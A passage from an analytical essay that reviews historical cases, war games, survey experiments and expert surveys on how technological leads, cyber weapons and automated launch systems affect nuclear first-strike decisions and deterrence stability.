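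People who worked on SDI tend to rate its influence more highly. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, its first chief scientist, writes that he believes it played some part in ending the Cold War. Podvig finds no sign that it substantially increased the Soviet military burden, and thinks it held up arms control. The archive is good evidence of what Soviet planners believed about their countermeasures, but it cannot establish that the countermeasures would have worked, because neither country built a shield to test them against.

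### Time to respond, and what faster production would change

| American lead | Began | Soviet response | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | Soviet test of a comparable design, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Mass production of warheads | Mid-1950s | Ability to devastate the United States in return, by the mid-1960s | About 10 years |
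| Tracking of missile submarines | Late 1960s | Longer-range missiles, by the mid-1970s | About 5 years |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | March 1983 (announcement only) | Plan in July 1987, first new weapon in service in April 1991 | 4 to 8 years |

The United States did not start a nuclear war to exploit its lead in any of these cases, and the Soviet Union responded in all of them. But there are very few cases. SDI never produced a working shield, and the two bombs and the mass production of warheads belong to one long period of superiority. If that leaves three separate opportunities, each with a 30 per cent chance of an American attack, the chance of seeing no attack would still be about one in three. The cases also involve the same two countries, and the leader was always a democracy with allies to consider. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, notes that good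 historians are wary of general lessons, which frustrates policymakers who want advice.

The record is better evidence that rivals respond than that leaders hold back, because the Soviet Union responded in many ways that did not depend on one person's character. Some of these did not require matching American technology. The Soviet Union could still have kept submarines near home or threatened Western Europe with tanks no matter how fast American factories worked.

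Other responses took years, and much faster production could make them too slow. During the four-year monopoly, American production capacity would have grown 16-fold if it had doubled every year, and about 17 million-fold if it had doubled every two months and materials had allowed. At the faster rate, the United States could have had thousands of bombs before the Soviet Union had one. The arguments in *NSC 68* about the limited effect of an atomic attack would then have been much weaker, though the moral and political objections would have remained. The bombs would also have needed aircraft to carry them, and even in mid-1950 the United States had only about 260 that could reach Soviet targets with them.

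A rival that obtained the same tools could respond faster. Chyba points out that an advantage shrinks when a technology spreads quickly, but also that technology can advance too fast for governments to negotiate rules for it. Soviet leaders settled on a plan for defeating Reagan's shield more than four years after his speech, and they spent part of that time negotiating. An interceptor constellation built in one year would have been in orbit before they had decided how to respond.

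## War games and survey experiments on decision-makers

The United States had perhaps three separate opportunities during the Cold War to exploit a large lead. Experimenters can put a similar choice to hundreds of people and change one detail at a time, although the participants are in no danger. They can also separate two motives for striking first, the fear of losing one's own weapons and the confidence that one can disable the enemy's.

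### War games with a cyber weapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested both motives in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the uprising scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt there and sends in security forces. In the invasion scenario, the neighbour attacks, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

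The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams, in almost the same words, that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A team could therefore have the weapon, the vulnerability, both or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, uprising | Cyber attack on nuclear command, invasion | Nuclear use, invasion |
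| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without the weapon | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | (included above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the uprising scenario. About 9 per cent used them after the invasion, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon. The rates in the two groups with the weapon were 21 and 11 per cent. If the four groups were about the same size, that is around six teams and three teams, so the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. It is much less likely to be chance that all nine teams had the weapon, since that would happen only about once in 500 times if the weapon made no difference.

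Fear of the weakness did not lead teams to strike first. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent said after the uprising scenario that the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the invasion scenario. Some doubted that they could launch at all. The game is weaker evidence about the fear a country would have if its submarines were becoming easier to find, because its missiles would still work but it might lose them by waiting.

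Some teams responded to the weakness by giving up control. One planned to let junior commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Another wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Schneider and colleagues support this finding mainly with quotations from the teams' plans, so it is less firmly established than the figures for nuclear use. The finding is still worrying because many players with the cyber weapon chose it as a less escalatory option. Against a team that planned nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack, that choice could have started a nuclear war.

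The cyber weapon also encouraged other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams whose invasion plans explicitly included counterforce, 20 relied on a cyber attack, 19 combined one with other forces, and four did not use one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. The better evidence of overconfidence is that some teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Using the weapon does not prove overconfidence, because the organisers had told players that it would probably work.

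A new production technology could therefore tempt a state even if the advantage it gave fell well short of the threshold. But nearly four-fifths of the teams that had the weapon and no weakness did not use nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. The organisers had deliberately made the weapon more effective than a real one would probably be against a network with many backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command networks create more incentive for deliberate escalation, which is another reason for states to keep those backups.

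A rival's general lead in technology may affect decision-makers less than a specific weapon would. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, according to the CSIS report *Algorithmic Stability*. A rival's manufacturing lead might likewise change little until the rival produced something that could find or disable nuclear weapons.

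### Threats backed by automated launch

A state that feared a disarming strike might let a computer order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the Soviet Perimeter system as fundamentally defensive for this reason, but warn that an aggressor could also use automation. Their experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation would make an aggressor's threats more convincing.

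In the experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear attack on Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading force. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions.

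| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Rose by 12 percentage points | Strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Rose | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | None: about 39% in both versions | Support fell by about nine percentage points |

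The citizens in the second experiment read a milder description, which did not say that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. That may be why the effect on their support was less clear. The members of Parliament read both versions, in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups. This design makes small differences easier to detect, but it may also have shown them what the researchers were testing.

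Oddly, automation made the politicians less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Automation's effect on threats was also limited, since 42 to 47 per cent of the first group of citizens still supported defying Russia.

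Those citizens put the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated, but the members of Parliament did not consider an accident significantly more likely with automation. One reason to worry is a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

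These experiments concern threats made during an invasion, so they do not show whether automation would deter a first strike. They also remove the doubt a real government would have about whether Putin had turned the system on. But they suggest that a state might find automation useful for more than protecting its ability to retaliate, and might keep it even after it stopped fearing the loss of that ability.

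Horowitz argues that doubts about a second strike encourage risky automation. The teams that turned to a dead hand when their command network was exposed fit this view. It is based on argument rather than experiment, though, and Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to assess AI's effect on stability.

### Choosing to strike first

The experiment that most closely resembles a decision about a disarming strike concerns North Korea. For *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Respondents read a fictional news story in which the United States considers a large airstrike to destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the chance of success, the expected deaths and whether the American weapons were nuclear.

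When a conventional strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, 41 per cent of respondents preferred to launch it, even though failure could mean 300,000 deaths in three American cities. At a 50 per cent chance, 23 per cent did. If failure always caused those deaths, the lower chance of success would raise expected deaths in the cities from 30,000 to 150,000, yet support fell by less than half. A majority preferred not to attack in every scenario where North Korea had not struck first.

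For a nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, 33 per cent of respondents preferred the strike, but 50 per cent would approve if the president ordered it. Raising the expected deaths to 1.1 million did not significantly change either figure. Some respondents seemed to treat a 90 per cent chance of success as certainty. Of those who read no estimate of the chance of success, a third thought a conventional strike had at least a 75 per cent chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, considered destroying them all impossible because the United States could not know where they all were.

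38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objected that the survey's story made war seem inevitable by leaving out diplomacy and America's ability to deter an attack. The story also warned that a strike would probably be less effective later, as North Korea's arsenal grew. Advisers might make the same argument about a rival that was building much better factories. But every group read the warning about North Korea, so the survey cannot show how much it increased support for a strike.

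People's answers also depend on the alternative they are given. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected deaths of American troops rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands might also accept it as a lesser evil if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. A leader who expected the enemy to attack first could find Pimpale's imagined strike with small, accurate warheads acceptable for the same reason.

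An earlier experiment asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional attacks on an al-Qaeda laboratory, which could not have retaliated. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) reports that few preferred the nuclear attack when both were equally likely to work. When the nuclear attack had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one 70 per cent, 51.4 per cent favoured the nuclear attack. That share rose to 68.6 per cent when the nuclear attack's advantage was larger, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. So moral reluctance alone may not stop a strike that looks effective and carries no risk of retaliation.

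Economists have also studied first strikes through games played for money. In the game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds. Either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything and can no longer strike back. Players did not attack out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared that others would, as did the householder and burglar in Schelling's example.

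*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a bargaining game in which one player's chance of winning a fight falls between two rounds. In each round, this declining player must accept the rising player's offer or fight. Players started fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, and communication and repeated play also made war less likely. The game is one of the closest tests of how advanced manufacturing might affect deterrence, though no experiment described here gave one side faster factories. A production technology that doubled capacity every few days would cause a very large shift in power, but nuclear retaliation would also be far worse than any loss in a laboratory game.

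### What experts think

Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers for *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, and concluded that emerging technologies make nuclear deterrence less stable. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the experts thought technologies such as AI increased the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. When Onderco and Zutt presented their findings, VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* named cyber technologies, AI and hypersonic weapons as the developments causing concern, but did not mention 3D printing or APM. Experts may consider production tools less dangerous, or it may only be that few people have asked them about such tools.

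*MAD and Taboo* reports surveys of 320 current and former American national security officials and 1,303 scholars of international relations. Majorities in both groups thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterrence but doubted they were much use for coercion. They also expected the taboo against nuclear use to restrain countries from striking first, some more than others.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports forecasts of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe will kill more than ten million people by 2045. Experts put it at 5 per cent, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at about 1 per cent. Because the two groups' estimates of the total risk differ fivefold, a survey would be a poor way to determine how much advanced manufacturing might add to it.

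### How closely players resemble leaders

Most of these participants had no authority to order a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public generally responded to new information in similar ways. But they also cite studies that found large gaps in how willing each group was to use nuclear weapons in the first place. The participants' responses may therefore be a more reliable guide to how better odds would affect leaders than to the percentage of leaders who would attack.

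Players in the war games at least had to decide in groups. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". An American president can order a nuclear strike without the cabinet's consent, so this restraint might be missing in a real crisis.

Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, or more restrained because they do not feel the fear of an approaching attack. In late 2021 Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to make the pressure more realistic by running virtual-reality experiments on nuclear decisions with students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. An earlier demonstration gave volunteers 15 minutes to decide whether to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them.

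Headsets cannot reproduce a leader's uncertainty about the facts, and most experiments remove much of it. Respondents in the North Korea survey read that a strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, but a real president would hear an estimate that nobody had been able to test. A cautious president might assume the true chance was much lower, while an overconfident one might treat success as certain. In the war games, the enemy never responded to a team's plan, so no team learned whether its cyber weapon worked.
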